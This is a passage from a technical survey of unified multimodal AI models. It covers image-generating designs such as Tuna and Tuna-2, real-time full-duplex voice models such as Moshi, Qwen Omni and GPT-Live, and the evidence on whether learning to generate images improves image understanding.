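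Tuna runs the two encoders in sequence. The VAE compresses the image, and a version of SigLIP 2, adapted to take the VAE's output instead of pixels, extracts the meaning. The language model uses the result both to read and to generate images. The VAE's output contains noise when Tuna generates an image but is always clean when it reads one, which avoids the captioning problem in Transfusion.

Show-o2 also builds one representation, but through two parallel paths from the VAE output. One path was trained to imitate SigLIP and captures meaning, while the other is a single layer that keeps detail. Liu and colleagues found that the combined representation captured meaning better than detail, which limited image quality. At 7 billion parameters, Show-o2 scored 0.76 on GenEval and Tuna scored 0.90.

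Tuna also beat versions with separate representations in its developers' tests, which is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. But BAGEL, which has separate representations and twice as many parameters, is better than Tuna at reading images, scoring 55.3 to Tuna's 49.8 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures. A shared representation probably helps at a given size, but a larger model can make up for lacking one.

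### Straight from pixels

The designs so far depend on networks pretrained to compress or recognise images. In *Tuna-2*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed these networks one at a time. Tuna-R drops the VAE and keeps SigLIP 2. Tuna-2 drops both and uses a simple layer to turn 16-pixel patches directly into tokens.

Without a VAE, the model has to produce pixels. Tuna-2 predicts the clean image $x_\theta$ from a noisy one and converts the prediction into a velocity for the flow-matching loss:

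$$v_\theta=\frac{x_\theta-x_t}{1-t}.$$

If a pixel's true value is 0.8 and its starting noise is 0.2, its value halfway through, at $t$ = 0.5, is 0.5. If the network predicts a final value of 0.7, the velocity is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. The true velocity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the squared error is 0.04. At $t$ = 0.9, the same mistake of 0.1 in the pixel gives a squared error of 1, 25 times as much. The loss therefore penalises a mistake of a given size most when the image is nearly finished.

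Pixels are so redundant that a network can easily learn superficial shortcuts. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid up to half the patches in every second example for the last 40% of pretraining. The model had to fill in the hidden patches when generating images and answer without them when interpreting images. In a smaller version of Tuna-2, this raised a counting score from 53.4 to 57.6, but GenEval only from 47.6 to 48.2 (out of 100).

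The table compares the three 7-billion-parameter models. OCRBench tests the reading of text in images, and V* tests finding small objects in large pictures.

| | Tuna | Tuna-R | Tuna-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | yes | no | no |
| Pretrained SigLIP 2 | yes | yes | no |
| OCRBench | 74.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| V* | 52.4 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| MMMU | 49.8 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| GenEval | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ImgEdit | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.09 |

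With each removal, the models got better at reading fine detail but slightly worse at drawing and editing. Tuna-R led on understanding early in training, but Tuna-2 overtook it as the data grew. That may explain why small encoder-free models have done badly in other experiments.

To compare quality and variety, which GenEval mostly doesn't measure, Liu and colleagues had each model make four images for each of 1,500 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to pick the best model each time. For quality, it picked Tuna-R in 36% of cases, Tuna-2 in 32% and Tuna in 22%. For variety, it picked Tuna-2 in 48%.

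Within the Tuna family, the paper's subtitle claim that pixel embeddings beat vision encoders is largely true for reading. But two models outside the family that use pretrained encoders scored far higher on V* than Tuna-2, which scored 59.2. BAGEL scored 70.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which only reads, scored 71.2.

SenseNova-U1 also works from pixels, but with a coarser grid. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024-pixel square image takes 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many as in Emu3.5. SenseNova-U1's developers found that larger images need stronger noise, because their neighbouring pixels are nearly alike and the same noise hides less of the content. They scale the noise with the square root of the number of tokens, which makes it twice as strong for a 2,048-pixel square image as for a 1,024-pixel one.

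### Depth maps, edges and robot actions

The same designs extend to signals other than text, pictures and video. 4M (2023) was an early any-to-any model for many kinds of signal. It used an encoder-decoder transformer and, like most such models, started from random weights, so it could not build on the knowledge in a pretrained language model. MODUS (2026) starts from BAGEL's 7-billion-parameter expert design and extends it to 15 modalities.

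*MODUS* divides the modalities into two groups. Depth maps, surface normals (which record the direction each surface faces), segmentation masks and edge maps look like pictures, so the model produces them with flow matching, as it does photographs. Text, object boxes and feature vectors from other networks become sequences of discrete tokens. For example, a box around the right half of an image becomes 500, 0, 999, 999, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. In each training example, the model receives one to three modalities and must produce another. The 29 million training samples have matching annotations of all these kinds, so training includes even rare pairings, such as producing edges from a depth map.

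Early versions sometimes produced surface normals when asked for a depth map, a failure specific to having many picture-like outputs. The developers found that the first few denoising steps determine which kind of picture appears, while the later ones refine it. The usual training schedule concentrates on the middle steps and neglects the early ones. Spreading training evenly over all the steps greatly reduced these errors.

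MODUS can also work in stages, for example by generating an edge map and then a photograph from it. *MODUS* reports that this often gives more coherent pictures. The model can check a finished image against the prompt by generating another modality from the image. This needs no separate evaluator, but an error in how the network interprets the prompt could also affect the check.

Reka's *Rho-1* (October 2026) describes a research preview of a 19-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that holds robot actions in the same context as text, images and video. Much like BAGEL, it has separate streams for understanding and generation that share attention. A version trained to take shortcuts in denoising generates an image or clip in eight passes.

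In Reka's demonstration, Rho-1 drew a lighthouse, put a box around it, animated the scene, changed the video to a snowstorm and described the difference between the two videos. Reka argues that a system assembled from specialist models loses time at each handover, and that each specialist sees only a narrow request. Rho-1 could use the earlier frames directly when it edited the video. It made a small slip in its reasoning, where it described the first video as sunny "with falling snow", but its final answer was correct. We can't tell from a single chosen conversation how often such slips occur.

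### How the designs compare

The table lists published scores in order of release. Most come from *Tuna-2*, but the scores for Chameleon and Transfusion come from Zhou and colleagues, and those for Emu3.5 come from its own paper. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Date | Size | How it makes images | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | May 2024 | 7 | discrete tokens | – | 0.39 |
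| Transfusion | August 2024 | 7.3 | diffusion | – | 0.63 |
| Emu3 | 2024 | 8 | discrete tokens | 31.6 | 0.66 |
| Janus-Pro | January 2025 | 7 | discrete tokens | 41.0 | 0.80 |
| BAGEL | May 2025 | 14 | flow matching | 55.3 | 0.88 |
| Show-o2 | June 2025 | 7 | flow matching | 48.9 | 0.76 |
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | 34 | discrete tokens | – | 0.86 |
| Tuna | December 2025 | 7 | flow matching | 49.8 | 0.90 |
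| Tuna-2 | April 2026 | 7 | flow matching, from pixels | 50.7 | 0.87 |

(BAGEL's GenEval score uses prompts that a language model had rewritten.)

In these scores, models that use continuous image representations do better than discrete-token models of the same size. Tuna, with 7 billion parameters, outscores the 34-billion-parameter Emu3.5, at least on GenEval, and the controlled experiments with Transfusion also favor continuous representations. But Janus-Pro beat both Transfusion and Show-o2 with discrete tokens, so training data and the choice of encoder can matter more than the loss. Emu3.5 also leads on tasks where its codebook should hurt most. It scored 4.41 on ImgEdit, ahead of Tuna's 4.31, and beat every model in its comparison at writing long English text inside images. Its larger codebook, far greater volume of training data and reinforcement learning, which included rewards for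 legible text, probably all contributed.

Recent models also score close to the maximum on GenEval, which checks only simple things, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between them are weak evidence of which makes better pictures.

Models that generate images still score lower at reading them than models that don't. Qwen2.5-VL, which has 7 billion parameters and doesn't generate images, scored 58.6 on MMMU, higher than every model in the table, including BAGEL, which has twice as many parameters. Emu3 scored 31.6, below the 35.7 of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023.

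## How do models listen and speak in real time?

Across ten languages, people in conversation take about 230 milliseconds on average to reply to one another, as Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues note in *Moshi* (2024). They also interrupt, talk at the same time and say "mm-hm" while listening. A voice model has to keep up with this pace and handle overlapping speech while the sound is still coming in.

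### The older chain

Early voice assistants based on language models, including the original ChatGPT Voice, chained separate models together. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote an answer, and a speech synthesiser read it out. Each step waited for the one before, so the delays added up to several seconds. The transcript kept only the words, so "Great, thanks" looked the same whether the speaker was pleased or furious. The chain also handled conversation as a series of separate turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10% to 20% of speaking time.

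These systems used a small model called a turn detector to decide when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that this rarely worked well because guessing too early cut the user off and guessing too late made the reply feel slow. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the three models with one that takes in and produces audio directly, which preserves tone and saves time. But it still waited for silence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), so a pause for thought or a passing noise could trigger a reply.

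### Turning sound into tokens

A spectrogram encoder like Whisper's is enough for listening, but a model that speaks needs tokens that a decoder can turn back into sound. A neural codec provides these tokens, much as an image tokeniser does for pictures.

Mimi, the codec that Défossez and colleagues built for their voice model Moshi, takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Its encoder shortens the sequence by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, which multiply to 1,920. Each output vector, or frame, therefore covers 80 milliseconds of sound, which gives 12.5 frames per second.

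Rounding each frame to the nearest entry of one codebook would lose too much detail, unless the codebook were impossibly large. Residual vector quantisation uses several small codebooks in a row, and each encodes what the previous ones missed. If $z$ is the encoder's vector and $e^{(q)}_j$ is entry $j$ of codebook $q$, the procedure is

$$r_1=z,\qquad k_q=\arg\min_j\|r_q-e^{(q)}_j\|,\qquad r_{q+1}=r_q-e^{(q)}_{k_q}.$$

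The codec stores the indices $k_q$, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. In the earlier example with image tokens, rounding (0.9, 0.2) to (1, 0) left a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), adding it to (1, 0) gives (0.9, 0.1), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

Mimi has eight codebooks of 2,048 = $2^{11}$ entries each, so a frame takes 8 × 11 = 88 bits, and a second of sound, which is 12.5 frames, takes 1,100 bits. The same second stored at 16 bits per measurement would take 384,000 bits, about 350 times as many. The codebooks hold only 16,384 vectors in total, but choosing one from each gives $2^{88}$ possible combinations.

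Tokens that were good for rebuilding sound represented speech poorly. Défossez and colleagues found that Mimi's first codebook had an error rate of 23.3% when telling apart similar sounds such as "beg" and "bag". Training that codebook to match the features of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, cut the rate to 6.5%. But listeners' ratings of the sound fell from 65.9 to 57.8 out of 100, probably because the other codebooks had to make up for what the first one no longer captured. The researchers therefore separated the first codebook from the other seven, which form a residual chain, and the decoder adds the two outputs. Ratings recovered to 64.0, and the error rate was 8.1%.

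### Moshi

Moshi, from the Paris research lab Kyutai, is built on Helium, a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters. Moshi represents each second of sound with 100 tokens, eight per frame, whereas the words spoken in that second take only three or four text tokens. Producing the audio tokens one after another is too slow for live use, so Moshi divides the work between two transformers. The large one, which starts with Helium's weights, takes one step per frame. A small one with six layers then predicts the tokens within the frame.

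Each frame has 17 tokens: eight for the user's voice, eight for Moshi's and one text token for what Moshi is saying. The model learns to predict both voices, but in live use the software replaces its predictions for the user with tokens from the microphone audio. Moshi therefore doesn't divide a conversation into turns. It can speak and listen in the same frame, which makes it a full-duplex system, and when it isn't speaking, it generates tokens that decode to near-silence.

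Défossez and colleagues call the text token the "Inner Monologue". It comes before the sound tokens in each frame, so the model generates each word before its sound. The extra token adds little computation and raised accuracy on spoken trivia questions from 7.3% to 22.8%, though Helium scores 56.4% on the written versions.

Training such a model requires recordings with each speaker on a separate track, which are rare. Most of Moshi's 7 million hours of audio had a single track, so software separated one speaker from the rest. Another 2,000 hours of phone calls, recorded with each caller on a separate track, gave Moshi real examples of people talking over each other. The researchers then used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue to train it to act as an assistant. At this stage they sometimes mixed a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's voice into the user's track, to imitate a microphone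 picking up the loudspeaker.

Moshi's delay comes mostly from its audio frames, which take 80 milliseconds each to collect. It also produces each frame's seven detail tokens one frame later than the token for speech content, because this made the generated speech noticeably better. The total delay is 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice. Delaying the detail tokens by two frames would have raised the theoretical delay to 240 milliseconds for only a slight further gain in quality.

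A short delay doesn't guarantee good conversation. In its slides about Moshi, Kyutai lists replying too quickly, staying silent and missing the point as remaining problems.

### Thinker and Talker

Alibaba's Qwen omni models use separate components to write a reply and to speak it. In the design from the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Thinker, a language model with image and audio encoders, writes the reply as text. The Talker, another autoregressive transformer, receives the Thinker's text and internal vectors as the Thinker generates them and produces speech tokens. The vectors help because text alone doesn't specify how a sentence should sound.

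According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker in this later version no longer receives the Thinker's vectors for text, because the words themselves contain practically the same information. It still receives features of the incoming sound and video, so a spoken translation can keep the original speaker's tone. Other software, such as a safety filter, can now edit the text before the Talker speaks it. If the Talker still used the Thinker's text vectors, it might say what the filter had removed.

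Speech can begin before the text is finished. The Thinker processes its input in chunks as they arrive. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a method called ARIA aligns pieces of text and speech before interleaving them, so the Talker can start from a partial sentence. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes the last steps, in which a small module fills in each frame's residual codebooks and a decoder that uses only past frames immediately turns the result into sound.

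### Keeping sound and picture in step

A video's frames and its soundtrack produce tokens at very different rates. If a model measured time by counting tokens, one frame with 200 patch tokens would seem to last far longer than a second of sound with six tokens, and the model could not easily connect a bark with the dog opening its mouth.

Time-aligned position codes number tokens by when they occur. Qwen2.5-Omni introduced them as TMRoPE, which extends the rotary codes for time, height and width used in Qwen's vision models. If each step of the time index stands for 40 milliseconds, a frame two seconds into the video gets index 50, and so does the sound at that moment. Patches of the same frame share the time index and differ in their height or width indices. Tokens also enter the sequence in time order, so the model can process the start of a call before the rest has happened.

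In Qwen3.8-Omni, each ordinary audio token covers 160 milliseconds. The model also receives timestamps as text, as Qwen3-VL does. For recordings with several channels, a separate encoder extracts cues about where a sound comes from. Its embeddings for one moment share a time index but have different spatial indices, much like the patches of a video frame.

### Watching, listening and speaking at once

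*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that takes in sound and video while it speaks. Like the Thinker, its language model writes only text, and a small decoder makes the speech. The language model therefore generates only three or four tokens a second, compared with about 25 if it produced speech tokens itself.

The model divides time into one-second windows. In each window it takes in the new picture and sound, decides whether to speak or keep listening, and writes a few words if it decides to speak. It can speak without being asked, for example to give a reminder.

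Shorter windows would let the model react faster, but they lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 0.65 with one-second windows to 0.45 with 0.2-second windows and 0.32 with 0.1-second windows. Cui and colleagues think that very short windows contain too little information for stable decisions. With one-second windows, an interruption may have to wait up to a second before it can affect the reply, compared with 80 milliseconds in Moshi.

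The model can also write text faster than it can say it. If it writes five seconds of speech in one second, the user hears remarks about a scene that has already changed. Cui and colleagues therefore trained the model to write only as much as it can say in the current window, and less if its speech has fallen behind. The model holds the last few words of each window until the next one, because pronunciation depends on what follows ("the" sounds different in "the apple" and "the car"). This timing made speech slightly less accurate, with an English word error rate of 3.93%, against 2.38% with a fixed amount of text per window.

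The evidence for full-duplex conversation with video is still limited. Cui and colleagues found few suitable benchmarks, and the one they used tests live commentary on sports videos without sound. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had a win rate of 54.4% on it, against 45.6% for the better of two rivals. The researchers offer only demonstrations of sight, hearing and speech together. In full-duplex mode, the model also accepts images of at most 448 pixels square, instead of 2,240.

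OpenAI released GPT-Live, its full-duplex voice model, in ChatGPT in July 2026. The model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, without a separate turn detector. At launch it did not support video or screen sharing. GPT-Live-1 became available to developers in September, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than the company's earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than turn-based systems had.

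### Measured delays

| System | What the figure measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| People | average time to reply | 0.23 seconds |
| Older chain | whole chain | several seconds |
| Moshi | lag between incoming and outgoing sound | 0.16 seconds in theory, 0.20 in practice |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 64 video frames to first word of text, on one graphics card | 0.59 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-Omni, sound only | end of request to first sound, including the network | 0.98–1.03 seconds |
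| Qwen3.8-Omni, sound and video | end of request to first sound, including the network | 1.21–1.35 seconds |

These figures are not directly comparable. Moshi's is its shortest possible reaction time, and it may wait longer. In the Qwen tests, the program signalled the end of each request, so the figures leave out the time a turn detector would need. The Qwen figures show the benefit of processing sound as it arrives, since a 20-second request took only about 50 milliseconds longer to answer than a 6-second one. Uberti and Malkani describe GPT-Live's responses as sub-second but give no exact figure.

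### Long reasoning and quick speech

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out a long chain of reasoning, but a caller would hear silence while waiting. The real-time version of Qwen3.8-Omni produces about 84 text tokens a second, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 24 seconds.

That version therefore answers without reasoning first. It scored lower than the standard model on a test of everyday video conversation (82.3 against 89.0) and on VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants (88.8 against 91.6). On a test of building web pages from spoken and visual instructions, it scored much lower on one part (45.1 against 56.7) and higher on the other (57.0 against 51.6). The two versions may differ in other ways, so skipping the reasoning may not explain all of these differences in score.

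One remedy is to reason while the user is talking. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (2025) proposes a model that does this and stops reasoning when the user finishes. At Qwen's speed, a model could generate about 500 tokens of reasoning during a six-second question. But the last few words of a question can change its meaning, and some of that reasoning would then be wasted.

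GPT-Live instead sends hard questions to a separate reasoning model and keeps talking while it waits. The reasoning model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and developers can now choose others, such as GPT-6 Astra. To save time, the system opens a session with the reasoning model when the call begins and loads the conversation into it in advance. Sound travels on its own path, so a slow web search can't interrupt the speech. When a long call outgrows the voice model's memory, a second copy loads a shortened version of the conversation while the first keeps talking, then takes over.

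Qwen's open-source framework for live conversation works similarly and lets users interrupt a spoken reply without cancelling the background task. *Context Spanning* (2026) proposes a general method for connecting full-duplex speech models to outside language models.

Delegating to a reasoning model has limits. Uberti and Malkani point out that small talk can cover only a short wait. The reasoning model also works from text, so the server has to sort overlapping speech into separate messages. Some of the tone and timing that full-duplex models preserve is therefore probably lost on the hardest questions.

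## Does learning to generate images improve understanding of them?

Models that generate images tend to score slightly lower on image understanding than models of similar size that don't, as in the MMMU comparison with Qwen2.5-VL. But those models also differ in training data and starting weights, so we can't tell from the scores whether learning to generate images harmed understanding.

Learning to generate images could improve understanding because the two tasks share some knowledge. To draw a bicycle leaning against a wall, a network has to represent how the parts fit together and which ones hide others, which also helps it answer questions about bicycles. Generation also gives more feedback per example, since a caption mentions only a few objects while an image provides a training signal for every pixel. However, the two tasks may interfere with each other if one set of weights does both,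 because they can need different features. To recognise a face, a network should ignore the lighting and grain of the photograph, but to redraw the photograph it has to keep them.

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that generating images could help. Training on image generation might improve the weights, so that the model answers better even when it draws nothing. Or the model might draw a picture while answering, much as a person sketches a map.

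### Unified models against their base models

*UniG2U-Bench*, from March 2026, tests both possibilities. It has 3,000 questions in seven categories, or regimes: real-world applications, geometry, physics, puzzles and games, charts, spatial intelligence, and perception. These divide into 30 subtasks, all chosen because drawing might plausibly help. The benchmark pairs each unified model with a vision-language model, ideally the one it was built from, and defines the gain as

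$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{unified model})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{base model}).$$

Of the 17 unified models that answered directly, without generating an image, 13 scored 0.2 to 7.8 points below their base models. The other four, BAGEL, Janus-Pro, AIA and MMaDA, scored 1.5 to 4.0 points above theirs.

However, none of those four was built from a vision-language model. BAGEL, Janus-Pro and MMaDA started from language models and AIA from Janus-Pro, so the benchmark used the closest available substitute as the baseline. The five models that did start from a vision-language model and kept training it all scored lower than their baselines, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. Some of these losses may be overstated. MammothModa2 lost the most, but a third of its drop comes from 200 geometry questions on which it scored 0 and its base scored 39%, which looks more like a formatting failure than lost ability. OneCAT-3B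 lost 3.3 points against a 7-billion-parameter base, but would have lost only 1.2 against the 3-billion version.

The benchmark's developers attribute the losses to interference between the two training goals, which they call an "alignment tax". They rule out forgetting because the unified models kept training on understanding data, but that data differed from what the base models had learned from, so the models could still have forgotten what the new mixture left out.

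Models usually did worse when they drew a picture first. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, for the seven models that the benchmark tested both ways.

| Model | Base model | Answers directly | Draws first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.4 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| OneCAT-3B | 34.5 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| MIO | 23.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Show-o2 | 33.4 | 31.6 | 26.6 |
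| ILLUME+ | 33.4 | 29.5 | 27.1 |

Drawing first hurt most when the original image already contained the answer in precise form. On charts, Ovis-U1 fell from 90% to 32% and ILLUME+ from 80% to 58%. Drawing helped most on problems with several spatial steps, where six of the seven models improved, by 1 to 15 points. BAGEL rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. Ovis-U1 fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on sliding puzzles, although the developers describe the gains on these two tasks as consistent.

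Most of the models drew badly, which is one possible explanation, but good drawings didn't guarantee better answers. GPT-4o rated how well the pictures carried out the intended step, and Show-o2's averaged 1.3 out of 5. When GPT-4o used OpenAI's separate image generator, its pictures for spatial questions averaged 4.35, yet its accuracy on those questions fell from 36% to 27%.

Training on generation may still have helped with spatial questions. When answering without drawing first, 10 of the 17 models beat their base models on spatial intelligence, compared with four overall. Many of those differences are only a point or two on 500 questions, which is within the range of chance.

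### The gap score

A unified model might answer a question correctly in text but not in an image. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in either form. For example, a picture shows three ducks and two other birds, and the model has to swap the numbers, either in words or by drawing the result. BAGEL answered 88% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text, 59% in images and 52% in both.

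The gap score comes from item response theory, a method for separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. Each model gets one ability for text, $\theta^{\text{text}}$, and one for images, $\theta^{\text{image}}$. The chance of success is $\sigma(\theta-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the difficulty of answering in that form and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. After fitting these values to the results, Wang and colleagues compute

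$$G=\frac{|\theta^{\text{text}}-\theta^{\text{image}}|}{1+|\theta^{\text{text}}-\theta^{\text{image}}|},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(G')=\operatorname{logit}(G)+2f-2s.$$

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, $f$ is the share of questions the model fails in both forms, and $s$ is the share it gets right in both. The final score is $G'$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

The adjustment can change the score a lot. For example, two models whose abilities differ by 1 both have a $G$ of 0.5. If one gets half the questions right in both forms and a tenth wrong in both, its gap score is 31. If the other gets a tenth right in both forms and half wrong in both, its gap score is 69. The gap score therefore partly measures how good a model is.

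The main argument for the score is its strong negative correlation with results on GIR-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks need understanding and generation together. Wang and colleagues, who report the correlation, conclude that a model must narrow the gap to do well on joint tasks. But a model that is better at everything would also do better on GIR-Bench, and the adjustment alone would lower its gap score. GapEval scores only eleven unified models, too few to separate these explanations. To show cause, researchers would have to narrow the gap in one model without changing its separate abilities, and see whether it got better at joint tasks.

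Their fine-tuning experiments are more informative because they change the models. They taught three unified models about 100 new or altered facts, such as that a picture of a microwave shows a camera. They trained OmniGen2 and Show-o on only question answering or only image generation, then tested both. Altering a fact in a model's answers barely changed its drawings, and vice versa. New facts transferred slightly more often than altered ones. BAGEL completely lost the untrained ability when trained this way, so they had to mix in its ordinary training data. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites a similar finding called "modal aphasia", in which a model learns to draw something accurately but can't reliably recall it in words.

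The generation side of a unified model may also hold visual detail that the understanding side doesn't use. *What Generation Knows* compared the two sides of six unified models on 2,084 pairs of images that differ in one small respect, such as a count or a colour. It treats the generation side as having an advantage in fine detail, and proposes extra training to make that detail available for answering questions.

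### Training from pixels

Comparisons of finished models can't control how each was trained. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, trained their own models, all starting from Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter language model Qwen3. The models take in and produce raw pixels with no pretrained visual encoder, so any visual skill has to come from the training being compared. Some learned only to understand images, some only to generate them, and some both. The joint models saw exactly as many understanding examples as the understanding-only ones.

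They tried three ways of routing the data. In the first, all tokens go through the language model's layers. In the second, all image tokens go through a separate branch that starts from random weights. In the third, only the noisy tokens of an image being generated go through that branch. The table gives average scores on groups of understanding tests and on GenEval2 for generation.

| Route | Training | General | Text and charts | Vision and space | GenEval2 |
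|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | one task only | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 |
| Everything shared | both | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 |
| All image tokens separate | one task only | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| All image tokens separate | both | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Only noisy image tokens separate | both | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 |

When the two tasks shared the whole network, learning to generate images slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse, lowering a measure of human preference from 7.05 to 5.92. When all image tokens had their own branch, the pattern reversed. Only the last design did well on both tasks, so whether they conflict depends partly on how the network divides the work. That model also trained on an extra task, rebuilding images from partly hidden copies, so its design may not fully explain its results.

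Wu and colleagues tested the features directly by freezing the fully shared models and training small networks on their internal vectors to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth. The jointly trained model's features worked better, especially those from its early and middle layers.

Wu and colleagues' geometry experiment is the most useful for this question. A model trained only for understanding averaged 66.1 on four tests of geometry and mathematics. Adding tasks of drawing and editing geometric diagrams raised the average to 69.1. Another model, trained to describe the same diagrams in words instead of drawing them, averaged 67.5. About half of the gain therefore came from studying more diagrams, and the rest from drawing them. On one of the four tests, the describing model scored slightly higher than the drawing model.

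Learning to generate images also seemed to improve the model's understanding of three-dimensional space. Training it to predict a scene from a new viewpoint, among other tasks, raised its average on nine spatial benchmarks from 57.2 to 59.0. The experiment had no comparison model trained to describe the extra images, so some of the gain may have come from the additional data.

### SenseNova-U1's claim

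*SenseNova-U1* claims "genuine synergy" between understanding and generation for a model that also works from pixels, based on two benchmarks. Uni-MMMU includes jigsaws, mazes, sliding puzzles and geometry problems in which drawing should help a model answer. RealUnify has six kinds of task in which understanding should improve a drawing and four in which drawing should improve understanding.

The smaller SenseNova-U1 averaged 35.0 on that part of Uni-MMMU, against 20.5 for BAGEL and 27.4 for Google's Nano Banana. Most of its lead over BAGEL came from jigsaws (87.3 against 48.0) and mazes (28.6 against 0). It did worse than BAGEL at geometry, with 24.2 against 32.8, and solved no sliding puzzles. On the RealUnify tasks where drawing is meant to help understanding, it scored 47.5 and BAGEL scored 35.8.

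These are good results on tasks that need both abilities, but they don't show that one ability improves the other. SenseNova-U1 might solve jigsaws just as well without drawing. RealUnify includes a version of each task in which the model answers directly, which could test this, but *SenseNova-U1* gives only the step-by-step results. It also doesn't compare the model's scores on these tests with those of its understanding branch before generation training. The paper's joint training experiment shows only that understanding stayed stable while generation improved quickly, which is evidence that the two tasks can coexist in a network with separate weights for each.

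### Which drawing tasks help

Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTaskonomy*, came closer to isolating the effect by giving BAGEL the same problem with two kinds of answer. Given a shuffled picture, the model either draws it with the pieces in the right order or writes down that order. The input and the reasoning are the same in both cases.

Training on drawn answers first and written answers afterwards worked well, and the gain grew with the number of drawn examples. Results were less consistent when the two were mixed from the start, or when the weights that both tasks share were frozen during the drawing stage. The second result suggests that the benefit comes from changes to those weights. On a second task, putting zoomed views in order, 100,000 drawn examples and 1,000 written ones did about as well as 10,000 written ones alone. Roughly 11 drawn examples therefore replaced one written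 example, which is worthwhile only if drawn examples are much cheaper to make.

They then trained BAGEL on each of 19 drawing tasks, followed by ordinary instruction data, and tested a wide range of abilities. Of the 19 abilities with enough test questions, five improved significantly after at least one drawing task. Predicting depth maps raised accuracy in judging 3D distances by 3.6 to 3.8 points, and marking objects' locations raised counting accuracy by 2.5 points. Reading text never improved. Testing 361 combinations at the usual 5% threshold should produce about 18 significant results by chance, so a single small gain is weak evidence. The gains in counting and judging distances are more convincing because 12 drawing tasks improved each ability.

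Ge and colleagues also computed the direction in which each task would change the shared weights. Abilities whose directions were more similar to those of the drawing tasks tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.80 across seven abilities.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree more on particular skills than their headline results suggest. Gains tend to appear in spatial reasoning and counting, and rarely in reading text. A test's average score can therefore rise or fall depending on its mix of these skills.

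A model's starting point may also matter. The five models in *UniG2U-Bench* that began as vision-language models and kept training all lost accuracy, perhaps because they could already read images well, so learning to generate them added little and could easily harm their existing abilities. But seven of the other eight models that lost accuracy began as text-only language models, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their losses are also harder to interpret, because the benchmark compared them with substitute baselines. Wu and colleagues' models also began with no visual ability, and their MMMU scores of about 43 left plenty of room to improve. These models are small, and size may matter too. A large network may have enough capacity to keep the two tasks from competing, or it may learn all the useful visual features without learning to generate images, but none of these experiments varies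 size enough to tell.

Results also vary with the data and the timing of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that the complexity of the data largely determined whether modalities helped or hindered one another. It also found evidence for training the modalities together from early on. This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, but they fine-tuned a finished model that could already do both tasks, whereas this evidence concerns pretraining.

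To isolate the effect, researchers would train three copies of one model from identical weights on the same questions and answers. The first copy would learn nothing else, the second would also learn to generate a set of extra images, and the third would also learn to describe those images in words, using as much computation as the second. Researchers would repeat this at several model sizes and with several random seeds, starting both from a plain language model and from a finished vision-language model. To test whether generating an image while answering helps, they would have each model answer with no image, with its own image and with a correct image supplied. This would show whether the model draws badly or whether even correct images don't help. Wu and colleagues' geometry experiment compares the three copies, but only for one subject and one model size. Ge and colleagues used three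 seeds and many subjects, but had no copy that described the images.

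## What can current systems do across modalities, and how is it measured?

Most leading commercial systems in late 2026 accept several modalities but produce only one or two. Their makers publish the input and output modalities, but usually very little about the architecture.

### Gemini Omni

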